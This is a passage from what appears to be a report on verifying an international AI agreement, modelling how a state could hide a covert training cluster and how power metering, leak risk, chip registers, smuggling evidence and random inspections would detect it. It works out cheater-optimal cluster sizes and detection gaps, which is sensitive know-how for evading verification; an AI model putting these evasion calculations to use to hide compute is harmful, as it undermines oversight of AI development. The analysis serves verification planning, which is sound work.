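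A cluster that shares a meter with a larger customer is also harder to detect. Parshall assumes that the cluster goes unnoticed if it uses less than a fifth as much electricity as its host, and would stand out above that. To test the second half of this assumption, Parshall added a simulated 16-chip site to the records of 804 real meters and looked for a rise in monthly energy use of at least 20% that lasted six months. This very simple check, which Parshall regards as the minimum a utility could achieve, missed 17% to 26% of the sites that should have been large enough to notice.

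### Averaging a noisy meter

Sometimes the verifier has no meter at the site, only one further up the line that also measures the power used by hundreds of other customers. The hidden load is then a small addition to a constantly fluctuating total. More readings can help, because random variation tends to average out and the hidden load does not.

Suppose the verifier knows the usual load on the line and subtracts it from each reading. What remains is the hidden load s plus random variation with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation in each reading is independent of the others, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. The strength of the evidence, z, is the hidden load divided by this remaining variation:

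z = s√n/σ

Squaring both sides gives z² = ns²/σ². The number of readings is proportional to the time T, and the hidden load is proportional to the number of chips N. So z² grows in proportion to:

N² × T

The verifier acts when z reaches a fixed level, chosen to keep false alarms rare. Doubling the number of chips makes z reach that level in a quarter of the time, so size acts as if it had an exponent of 2. A whole run lasts T = W/N, so the total evidence is proportional to N × W. Halving the cluster therefore halves the evidence, even though the run takes twice as long.

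Suppose, for illustration, that the other customers' use varies by 100 kW from one hourly reading to the next, and that the verifier acts when z reaches 5. The verifier would need about 370 readings, or 15 days, to act on a 26 kW site, and 62 days to act on a site half that size.

The verifier has almost no chance of noticing the 26 kW site in the first few days, but is almost certain to have noticed it after a month. The formula e^(−Λ) uses a constant detection rate, which spreads the risk evenly over the period and makes very short runs look riskier than they are.

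The calculation also assumes that successive readings vary independently, which is not true of real loads. Parshall examined a substation meter on the Caltech campus with a load of about 1 MW. If the readings had been independent, averaging over 128 seconds instead of 8 would have cut the variation to a quarter, but it stayed between 4.6 and 5.5 kVA (1 kVA is roughly 1 kW here). Buildings switch equipment on and leave it on, so successive readings drift together, and a longer average does not remove the drift.

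Two meters on either side of the same transformer agreed to within about 0.3 kVA, so meter error would not hide a 26 kW site. At night, the jump in load from such a site switching on would be seven or eight times the typical variation over a minute or two. During the day, ordinary equipment caused larger jumps, of 30 to 53 kW, about once a day.

Parshall reduced this background by subtracting downstream meter readings, leaving only unmetered load. The largest daily jumps, averaged over a minute or two, fell to between 19 and 24 kW, just below the size of the site. Because this method detects changes in load, it would not detect a site that was already running when monitoring began until the site stopped or restarted.

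When averaging stops helping, extra time adds little evidence, and detection depends mainly on whether the cluster is large compared with the background. In one test, Parshall added simulated sites to recordings from a section of the campus network with a load of about 1.2 MVA. In the March and summer recordings, the detector picked up a 16-chip site switching on in 18% to 24% of runs and a 32-chip site in 91% to 99%. When these percentages are converted to detection rates per start, doubling the size multiplied the rate by 9 to 23, which gives a β of roughly 3 to 4.5.

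This rise is steeper than the averaging formula predicts, but it applies to one line and one doubling in size. On a busier line, it would presumably occur at a larger size. The detector also raised between 5 and 21 false alarms a week at this setting, and it never detected the 16-chip site in the winter recordings.

The background is different for a meter on a declared data centre, where much of the variation comes from the facility's own chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham note that the power draw of chips training together rises and falls in step, so their combined signal grows with N, while independent fluctuations grow only with √N. If those fluctuations are the main source of noise, z² grows with N × T and β is 1. Their tests also suggest that hiding from such a meter takes much more compute: 93% more for one disguise and 267% more for a less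 effective one.

Two other technical signals seem less useful for finding a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a cluster's external network traffic to be modest and irregular, since most of a training run's traffic stays within the building. The amount probably depends little on the number of chips. Sensors can also pick up vibration and noise from cooling fans and compressors, but only from close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but can't be used to search a country.

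### Leaks from people who know

A covert run also needs people, and any of them might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this risk to test whether supposed conspiracies such as a faked Moon landing could stay secret. It assumes that each person who knows has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. For a group of n people, the yearly rate of exposure is:

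φ = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt), the same form as the chance of detecting a covert run. When p × n is small, φ is almost equal to p × n, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the yearly risk. If staff grew in proportion to the number of chips, β would be 1.

The formula understates the risk of exposure for very large groups. The rate φ can never exceed 1 a year, so even if somebody were certain to leak within a year, the model would give only a 63% chance of exposure in that year. Using p × n as the rate instead avoids this problem and makes little difference for groups of a few hundred.

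Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out:

| Case | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Each estimate assumes that the chance of exposure had reached 50% when the secret came out. Recalculating the estimates from the numbers in the table gives the same results, but the inputs are much less reliable than the arithmetic. The 30,000 people in the first row are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 had known, p would be about 0.00012, or 30 times as high.

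Grimes deliberately chose high staff numbers to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But the choice of cases biases the result in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and any that never did are missing from the data. Grimes acknowledges this bias and thinks the high staff numbers more than make up for it, but nobody can check that without knowing about the secrets that lasted.

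nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the original formula fails when the number of people changes over time. It produced curves in which the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the years passed. The error does not affect groups of constant size. Grimes accepted the point, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) adds up the rate over time instead. This report uses the same cumulative hazard for covert runs.

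A second critic in the same discussion objected that three cases cannot support a general value of p when one is more than 50 times as large as the other two. The journal's editor replied that Grimes had used the lowest value, so the conclusions were cautious. That is a fair defence of a paper arguing that huge conspiracies would fail, but it is less useful to a verifier, who wants to know how often small ones fail. At the lowest value, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

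There may be no single value of p. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility": people are more likely to reveal a secret when they have much to gain and little to lose. Pay, ideology, fear of prison and the ease of reaching a foreign government would all affect p. The verifier can influence some of these, so p depends partly on its policy.

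A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the FBI case, superiors ignored several hundred letters about faulty forensic work that the chemist Frederic Whitehurst sent them between 1992 and 1997. Grimes's six years measure the time until the scandal became public, not the time until somebody objected.

### Technicians and researchers

The number of people who know about a covert run does not rise in proportion to the number of chips. More chips mean more failed parts for technicians to replace. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one technician visit a year and that a run spread over 130 such sites would occupy one or two people full time. At that ratio, 20,000 chips would need 10 to 20 technicians. A single large building might need fewer because nobody would have to travel between sites.

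The number of researchers who design the model and supervise its training depends on the project rather than the cluster size, because training a model on 5,000 chips takes them through much the same work as training one on 80,000. The risk that this team leaks therefore belongs in the baseline rate λ0.

The next table assumes 100 researchers per cluster and 15 technicians per 20,000 chips. The team size is illustrative. The last two columns use the lowest and highest values of p from Grimes and assume that everyone involved knows what the cluster is for.

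| H100 chips | Duration | People | Person-years | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 104 | 830 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 115 | 230 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 160 | 80 | 0.03% | 2% |

If technicians were the only staff, the person-years would be the same in every row. The researchers make the small cluster much riskier because they have to keep the secret for eight years instead of six months. At 20,000 chips, technicians are 13% of the staff, so the combined exponent for staffing is about 0.13. Guards, electricians and other support staff would add to the total, and some of these groups would grow with the site.

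These leak rates are low compared with the baseline of 0.1 a year used in the earlier examples. For 100 researchers to produce that baseline, each would need a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the project, which is four times the highest estimate from Grimes and more than 200 times the lowest. Historical leak rates alone would not justify this assumption, but it is not absurd for a project that breaks an international agreement, because a defector could expect protection from another government.

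### Whistleblowers and interviews

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) informally ranks eight ways to deal with secret AI projects by their benefits and drawbacks, and puts whistleblowers first. It recommends secure, anonymous channels and strong incentives to use them. Its model for the incentives is a US programme that pays people who report financial crime between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to a whistleblower's family might also help, since a government could otherwise punish relatives who stay behind.

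The financial model may not carry over easily. A regulator can fine a company and share the money, but it is unlikely to collect a fine from a government that has broken an agreement, so the verifier would probably have to fund the rewards itself.

A verifier could also take the more active approach of interviewing researchers. Scher estimates that the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor individually. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Suppose 10,000 researchers have the necessary skills, 100 of them work on a covert run, and the verifier interviews 1,000 of the 10,000 at random each year. About ten of those interviewed would be members of the covert team. If each of those ten interviews had a 1% chance of exposing the project, the detection rate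 would be about 0.1 a year, enough to account for the entire baseline rate in the earlier examples.

All of these numbers except the size of the pool are illustrative, and the 1% is the hardest to defend. A government could coach its researchers or keep them away from the verifier. Even then, the verifier might notice that some well-known specialists had stopped publishing or were never available. Polygraphs are unlikely to add much. US intelligence agencies use them, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

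Whistleblowers and interviews both rely mainly on the research team, so they raise the baseline rate of detection and add the most risk to long runs. They can also reveal where the cluster is. If a credible report names a building, inspectors can check that building instead of searching thousands of similar ones, and satellite images or meter readings that meant little before may then be enough to confirm the report.

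### What happens when AI does the research

AI systems could take over much of the core team's work. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. AI systems are easy to copy, and they have no family, no conscience that a reward could appeal to and no need to cross a border. Scher considers them considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

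The baseline rate would fall as a result, making it safer to use a small cluster for a long time. In the example with β = 2, a baseline of 0.1 a year and a best cluster size of 20,000 chips, the chance of detection was 33%. If automation shrank the human team enough to cut the baseline to 0.025 a year, the best size for the cheater would fall to 10,000 chips. The run would take four years instead of two, and the chance of detection would drop to 18%.

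Technicians are harder to replace, because somebody has to change parts in the servers by hand. Software can predict failures and tell a less skilled worker what to do, which might reduce the number of people who understand what the cluster is for. If the research team shrank from 100 people to 10, technicians would make up 60% of the staff at 20,000 chips, and the staffing exponent would rise from 0.13 to 0.6. The leak risk would still be much lower, because total staff would fall from 115 to 25.

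AI systems that do research also need chips, so an operator who automates research must either accept a slower training run or use a larger cluster. Scher also points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A verifier could therefore monitor AI systems at declared data centres to check whether anyone is using them for forbidden research, though this would not help with systems that run entirely inside the hidden cluster.

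### Comparing the signals

The exponents in the table below follow from the mechanisms and counts described above, and none is a published estimate. Most apply to only part of the range of cluster sizes a cheater might choose.

| Signal | Mechanism | Implied β | Size range | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Equipment becomes distinctive at large sizes | Very high at the threshold, near 0 elsewhere | Threshold between about 3 and 10 MW | Weak to moderate: one classifier, four small facilities, no concealment |
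| Search through look-alike buildings | Fewer buildings resemble a large cluster | 0.4 to 1.2 | 16 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Weak: derived from counts made for other purposes |
| Steady load on the cluster's own meter | Round-the-clock use is rare among businesses | Near 0 | 16 chips and above | Moderate, if the verifier can trust the utility's data |
| Change in load on a shared line | Signal must exceed ordinary jumps in use | 3 to 4.5 | 16 to 32 chips on a line of about 1.2 MVA | Weak: simulated sites added to recordings from one campus |
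| Long-term average of a noisy meter | Evidence grows with signal squared times time | 2 | Loads smaller than the background variation | Sound mathematics, but real loads drift |
| Training rhythm at a declared data centre | Chips work in step while other fluctuations partly cancel | 1 | Large declared facilities | Simulation only |
| Leaks by technicians | More chips need more repairs | 1 | Any size | Weak: leak rates from three cases differ by a factor of 60 |
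| Leaks by the research team | Team size depends on the project | 0 | Any size | Weak for the rate, stronger for the exponent |

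## How much of the risk comes before training starts?

All the signals compared above come from a cluster that is already running. Before that, the operator has to get the chips, find or build a site and connect it to power. Sellers, customs officers, builders and satellite analysts may notice these steps. The run's set-up exposure is the risk that they do.

Exposure during set-up depends on how many chips the operator acquires, not on how long they run. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 20,000 chips cost about $625 million whether the run lasts a month or ten years. A smaller cluster can do the same amount of training with fewer purchases by running each chip for longer.

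### Adding set-up exposure to the model

Suppose that acquiring and installing each chip adds the same small amount, κ, to the cumulative hazard. This is reasonable if every chip, or every shipment of a given size, gives somebody a separate chance to notice. A cluster of N chips then adds κN before training begins. Once it is running, the baseline rate λ0 applies for W/N years. If the rest of the detection rate is proportional to the number of chips (β = 1), it adds bW at any cluster size. The total is:

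Λ = κN + λ0W/N + bW

Differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives κ = λ0W/N², so the best size for the cheater is:

N* = √(λ0W/κ)

The example run needs 40,000 chip-years. For illustration, let κ be 0.1 per 20,000 chips, λ0 be 0.1 a year, and the size-dependent rate be 0.1 a year at 20,000 chips. The best size is then about 28,000 chips, and the run takes 17 months.

| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Hazard from set-up | Hazard while running | Set-up share | Chance of detection |
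|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 0.03 | 1.00 | 2% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 39% |
| 28,000 | 17 months | 0.14 | 0.34 | 29% | 38% |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40% | 39% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% | 48% |
| 160,000 | 3 months | 0.80 | 0.23 | 78% | 64% |

If set-up exposure is ignored, the largest cluster is always safest at β = 1, and a cluster of 80,000 chips has a 22% chance of detection. Including set-up exposure raises that chance to 48%. At the safest cluster size, the hazard from set-up equals the baseline hazard over the whole run, at 0.14 each.

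The best cluster size now grows with the square root of the amount of work, so four times the work doubles both the best size and the duration. The next table keeps the same rates and varies the training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-years | Best size (N*) | Duration | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 40 | 900 | 16 days | 1% |
| 10^25 | 400 | 2,800 | 7 weeks | 3% |
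| 10^26 | 4,000 | 8,900 | 5 months | 10% |
| 10^27 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 17 months | 38% |
| 10^28 | 400,000 | 89,000 | 4.5 years | 94% |

Under the earlier model, a cheater would hide 20,000 chips and finish the job in less than 18 hours. With set-up exposure included, the cheater would use 900 chips for 16 days to do the same job. The first row is discouraging for a verifier because a run at the draft agreement's 10^24 limit has only a 1% chance of being detected, even though the same detection rates would catch more than a third of the largest runs considered so far.

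If the running signals grow more steeply, the best cluster size levels off as runs get larger. For β = 2, the formula becomes N* = √(λ0W/(κ + bW)). With the earlier value of b, the best size is about 16,000 chips for the example run and 19,000 for a run four times as large, and it can never exceed 20,000.

A verifier can raise κ by checking purchases more closely or raise λ0 by encouraging leaks. At β = 1, quadrupling either one gives a 53% chance of detection once the cheater has adjusted. Closer checks on purchases delay the cheater more, because the cheater adjusts to the higher κ by using 14,000 chips for almost three years, compared with 57,000 chips for less than nine months under the higher λ0.

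### How many chips are unaccounted for?

The supply of chips also limits the size of a hidden cluster. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026, Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Of these, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million, which they use as a rough upper bound.

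The last step is a judgement, and the figures behind it can change by as much as the bound itself. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an error in Oracle's figures, discovered in April, had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. If a million is 5%, the total of about 20 million must be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it estimates each large buyer's share from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' reports and companies' capital spending, rather than by tracing individual chips. Its estimate for the chips that Google designs for itself ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference large enough to fill 70 clusters of 20,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also covers only who owns the chips, not where they are or what they are used for. A company with well-documented purchases could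 therefore help its government hide a cluster, so a million is not a strict upper limit.

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a verifier could account for most of it by examining those companies' records. But the total is also growing quickly, so the same unaccounted-for share represents more compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025. If the total grew at the same pace in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and 5% of that would be 2.5 million.

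At the illustrative κ, secretly acquiring a million chips would add 5 to the cumulative hazard, so the chance of detection before training began would be above 99%. The bound therefore matters mostly for chips hidden before anyone was checking.

### What smuggling cases show about detection

Since October 2022, the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling of these chips provides the best available evidence on how often large, illicit purchases go unnoticed.

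Smugglers have moved many more chips than a covert run would need. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a Center for a New American Security paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had put the chance of more than 12,500 at only 50%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A 20,000-chip cluster would be 3% of that median.

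Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They came to light in several ways:

- US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.
- Bloomberg compared the 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported with the 86,000 or so that Nvidia counted at its sites.
- Singapore's authorities arrested three people over the true destination of servers worth $390 million.
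- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a gap in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to match.
- The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million.
- Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites.

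The methods differ greatly in how much they detect. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and the shipments it found are worth less than 1% of the Malaysian trade gap. However, the trade gap doesn't identify any buyers.

It is hard to tell from these cases how quickly the risk grows with size. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the volume in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, but the list also includes a student with six chips. Calculating a detection rate for each size would require knowing how many operations of that size went unnoticed. Size did attract attention in one case, where an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. According to Grunewald and Fist, the chips still reached the buyer in China.

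Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate to estimate the total. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. The median is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If acquiring 20,000 chips carried the same risk, a 10% chance of detection would correspond to a set-up hazard of 0.105, almost exactly the illustrative value, and the best cluster size would stay near 28,000 chips. At 25%, the hazard would be 0.29 and the best size would fall to 17,000. At 80%, the best size would fall to 7,000.

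A treaty verifier might do better than this, because the US has put little money into catching smugglers. Grunewald and Fist report that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that the agency responsible spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. They estimate that smugglers could spend 15 times the agency's budget for AI chip enforcement. But a government hiding its own cluster has advantages that smugglers lack, since it controls its customs service and can tell its police not to investigate.

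The smuggling cases also show a weakness in the model, which places all of the set-up risk before training starts. Most of these cases were discovered after the chips had moved. Epoch AI points out that detecting a shipment is easier than stopping it, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. Evidence about a purchase may therefore emerge partway through a long run, or only after a short one has finished.

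### New chips and existing chips

An agreement could make new chips much harder to get than they are for smugglers today. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Inspectors would need to watch very few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

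In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register that would record each chip at manufacture, then track its later owners, location and declared purpose. They warn that the register would become symbolic without routine checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run takes so many chips.

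A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a register lists 20 million chips and 20,000 of them are missing. Each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance that n checks find none is about e^(−n/1,000). A hundred checks give the illustrative set-up hazard of 0.1, and about 2,300 give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Doubling the number of missing chips would double the hazard, which matches the proportionality in κN. The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that owners cannot replace missing chips with fakes.

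Chip tracking also works for small clusters, which satellite images do not. Baker and colleagues expect chain-of-custody checks to remain useful even if a cheater splits training among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing chips in transit becomes easier when the thief needs fewer, but see no particular cluster size at which tracking fails.

For chips that already exist when an agreement begins, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating them once through declarations and inspections, then monitoring them with cameras or security features on the chips. They consider tracking chips more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors can notice if an owner removes a declared chip, but random audits cannot check chips that were never declared.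 A cheater who already has undeclared chips would therefore use those before trying to buy or divert others.

### Building the site

Building a data centre leaves traces that a finished one may not. The clearest example is in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company now runs a small commercial site off Hainan, so the basic technology works.

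Teague and colleagues conclude that a verifier would be most likely to detect such a project during construction. They assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards in the world could make the large steel pressure vessels the operator would need. The operator would also need a heavy power cable from the shore. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and radar images can reveal ships that have switched off their tracking signals.

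After construction, the same satellites would be of little use, because neither cameras nor radar can detect a data centre 35 metres down. In most coastal waters, it would warm the surface by less than the temperature varies naturally. A microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but it would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms produce the same tone.

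Maintenance would expose the site again. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Faulty network connections often need a technician, though not every interruption does, and on the seabed a repair means raising the whole capsule. Teague and colleagues expect the resulting ship traffic to be detectable throughout the run, unless the operator pays for a lot of spare equipment. The number of repairs grows with chip-years, so this risk belongs in the model's bW term, which is the same for large and small clusters.

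Teague and colleagues consider sites on land more likely than sites at sea. An underground data centre in a mine is much easier to repair than one at sea, and its builders could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart also note that methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other projects. An ordinary-looking industrial building is even easier to disguise, since deliveries and staff attract little attention. Teague and colleagues think that sites on land may be easier to find once they are running, but that the difficulty of hiding construction at sea probably outweighs this.

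Such sites can be compared by the product of κ and λ0, because at the best cluster size, set-up and baseline together add 2√(κλ0W) to the hazard. If a site made set-up four times as risky and cut the baseline to a quarter, the chance of detection would remain 38%, but the cheater would use 7,000 chips for almost six years instead of 28,000 for 17 months. Even that cut in the baseline seems optimistic, because much of the baseline comes from people who might talk, and moving the chips underwater doesn't make researchers less likely to do so.

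For sites on land, Baker and colleagues suggest two checks on construction. Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a customer that buys these components but has declared no data centre. Inspectors could also compare the design of a declared data centre with the finished building to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

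### Chips hidden before an agreement

All of these checks depend on somebody watching at the time. Teague and colleagues acknowledge that if an operator laid its cable before verification began, satellites would have no distinctive activity to detect. Likewise, a company that buys 20,000 chips before an agreement, in a country with no export restrictions, is an ordinary customer.

If the cluster was hidden before the agreement, the risk of detection during set-up has already passed, so the κN term drops out and the earlier model applies. At β = 1, the cheater would use every chip it had hidden, with a 33% chance of detection for 20,000 chips and 21% for 100,000. A cheater who started from nothing after the agreement would face at least a 38% chance. At β = 2, the best size is again 20,000 chips, and a cheater with more would leave the rest switched off.

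A cheater could also add chips to an existing hidden stock. Every extra chip carries the full set-up risk, so the target remains 28,000 chips. Going from 20,000 to 28,000 would cut the chance of detection only from 33% to 32%, so a hidden cluster would probably stay close to its original size once an agreement is in force.

That makes the first count of chips especially important. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking covers all new production, no more chips can leak out, so the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The verifier can still search later, since a cluster missed by the first count gives off signals as it runs, but the first count determines how large that cluster can be. If 5,000 chips stay hidden, the example run takes eight years and has a 63% chance of detection, compared with 21% if 100,000 stay hidden.

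The verifier can also investigate past purchases. Epoch AI pieced together two years of smuggling from court documents, press reports and market data, mostly after the event. Such estimates are too coarse to reveal 20,000 missing chips, or 0.1% of the stock. To detect a gap that small, the verifier would need sales records that list individual chips and their buyers, but Grunewald and Fist found that American chip companies often do not know where their products end up. A government that expects an agreement can set chips aside during the years of negotiation, so Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips among the measures that have to start early.

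## What happens under random inspections, and when the chips are split across many sites?

Inspectors can look for a covert run with random checks. If the cheater's chips are on a register, inspectors can examine a sample of the registered chips. If not, they can visit a sample of the buildings that might contain the cheater's chips. In both cases, a cheater gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because each check is less likely to hit the smaller target but the inspectors make more checks before the run ends. Splitting the chips among many small sites can help the cheater more, though it makes training less efficient and means more people know about the run.

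### Sampling registered chips

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes chips whose built-in software saves a record of the model held in memory at random moments, on average once every ten days in the worked examples. The record stays on the chip, so an inspector can later compare it with the owner's declared training history. A single chip with a record that the owner cannot explain exposes the whole run.

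Suppose a run uses a share b of the registered chips, and the verifier examines s chips while it lasts. (This b is not the constant b in the power law.) Each examination misses the run with probability 1 − b, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − b)^s. An operator who makes the run k times as long needs only b/k of the chips, but the inspectors now have time for ks examinations. The chance of detection becomes:

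1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

The table shows this for b = 0.2, the largest share Shavit considers, with enough examinations for a 90% chance of detection at the original length.

| Length of run | Share of chips used | Examinations during the run | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 20% | 10.3 | 90.0% |
| 2 times | 10% | 20.6 | 88.6% |
| 10 times | 2% | 103 | 87.6% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 1,032 | 87.3% |

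The expected number of hits is 2.06 in every row. The actual number varies slightly more from run to run when each hit is less likely, which makes a run with no hits a little more likely. The chance of detection never falls below 1 − e^(−bs), or 87.3%, however long the run. If the original run used only 1% of the chips, the longest possible run would lower the chance of detection from 90% to 89.9%, and no operator would wait 100 times as long for a model to get that reduction.

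Shavit also proves that using more chips for less time never lowers the chance of detection. Each chip is less likely to save a record if it trains only briefly, but more chips end up holding one. For example, 100 chips training for 30 days and 1,000 chips training for three days both save about 300 records. In the smaller cluster, many of these are on the same chips, so only about 95 chips hold a record. In the larger cluster, about 260 do, so a random sample of chips is more likely to include one. The published proof leaves a logarithm out of a derivative, but the corrected expression is also never negative, so the theorem holds.

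### How many chips to examine

Detecting small violations takes far more inspections than detecting large ones. For a world stock of 10 million chips, Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take 2.4 million inspections. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 6,000, and one of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP would take 58.

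For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, on chips three times as fast as an H100, the figure is 232,000 examinations. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 in 2021.

Catching the example run with 90% probability takes about 1,150 examinations a year if the register lists 20 million chips. Catching a run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand times as many.

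### What the sampling result assumes

The verifier can only inspect chips it knows about. Shavit notes that owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. The verifier would then have to sample from all their chips together, which takes more examinations.

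Inspectors also need records that last and that distinguish an illegal run from a legal one. A record from early in a run looks the same as one from a smaller, legal run, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Records that last can still expose the cheater after training ends. At 1,150 examinations a year, inspectors would expect 1.15 hits in the year after a 20,000-chip run and 4.6 in the year after an 80,000-chip run. Lasting records therefore make large clusters riskier, although a cheater caught after training already has the model.

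Finally, inspections have to continue at a steady rate. If the verifier in the table stopped after 10.3 examinations, a run ten times as long would cut the chance of detection from 90% to 19%. An inspection programme that loses its funding after a few quiet years gives cheaters a reason to train slowly on few chips.

### Training one model at many sites

A cheater can split undeclared chips across several sites. But in ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

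DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from 2023, greatly reduces the data that sites need to exchange. Each site trains its own full copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps. The sites then average their changes, update the shared model and start again from the new version. With 500 steps between exchanges, communication falls 500-fold, and the original experiments found only a small loss of performance.

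However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them produces a poorer update than closely synchronised chips would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a trade-off for the reduced communication. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

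Large sites with dedicated cables avoid most of this slowdown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network of 23 data centres, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, that would take at most 5% longer than a single campus to train a model. But each data centre would draw hundreds of megawatts, far too much to hide from a satellite. Verifiers are concerned with small sites, which would probably use ordinary internet connections.

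### How much efficiency is lost

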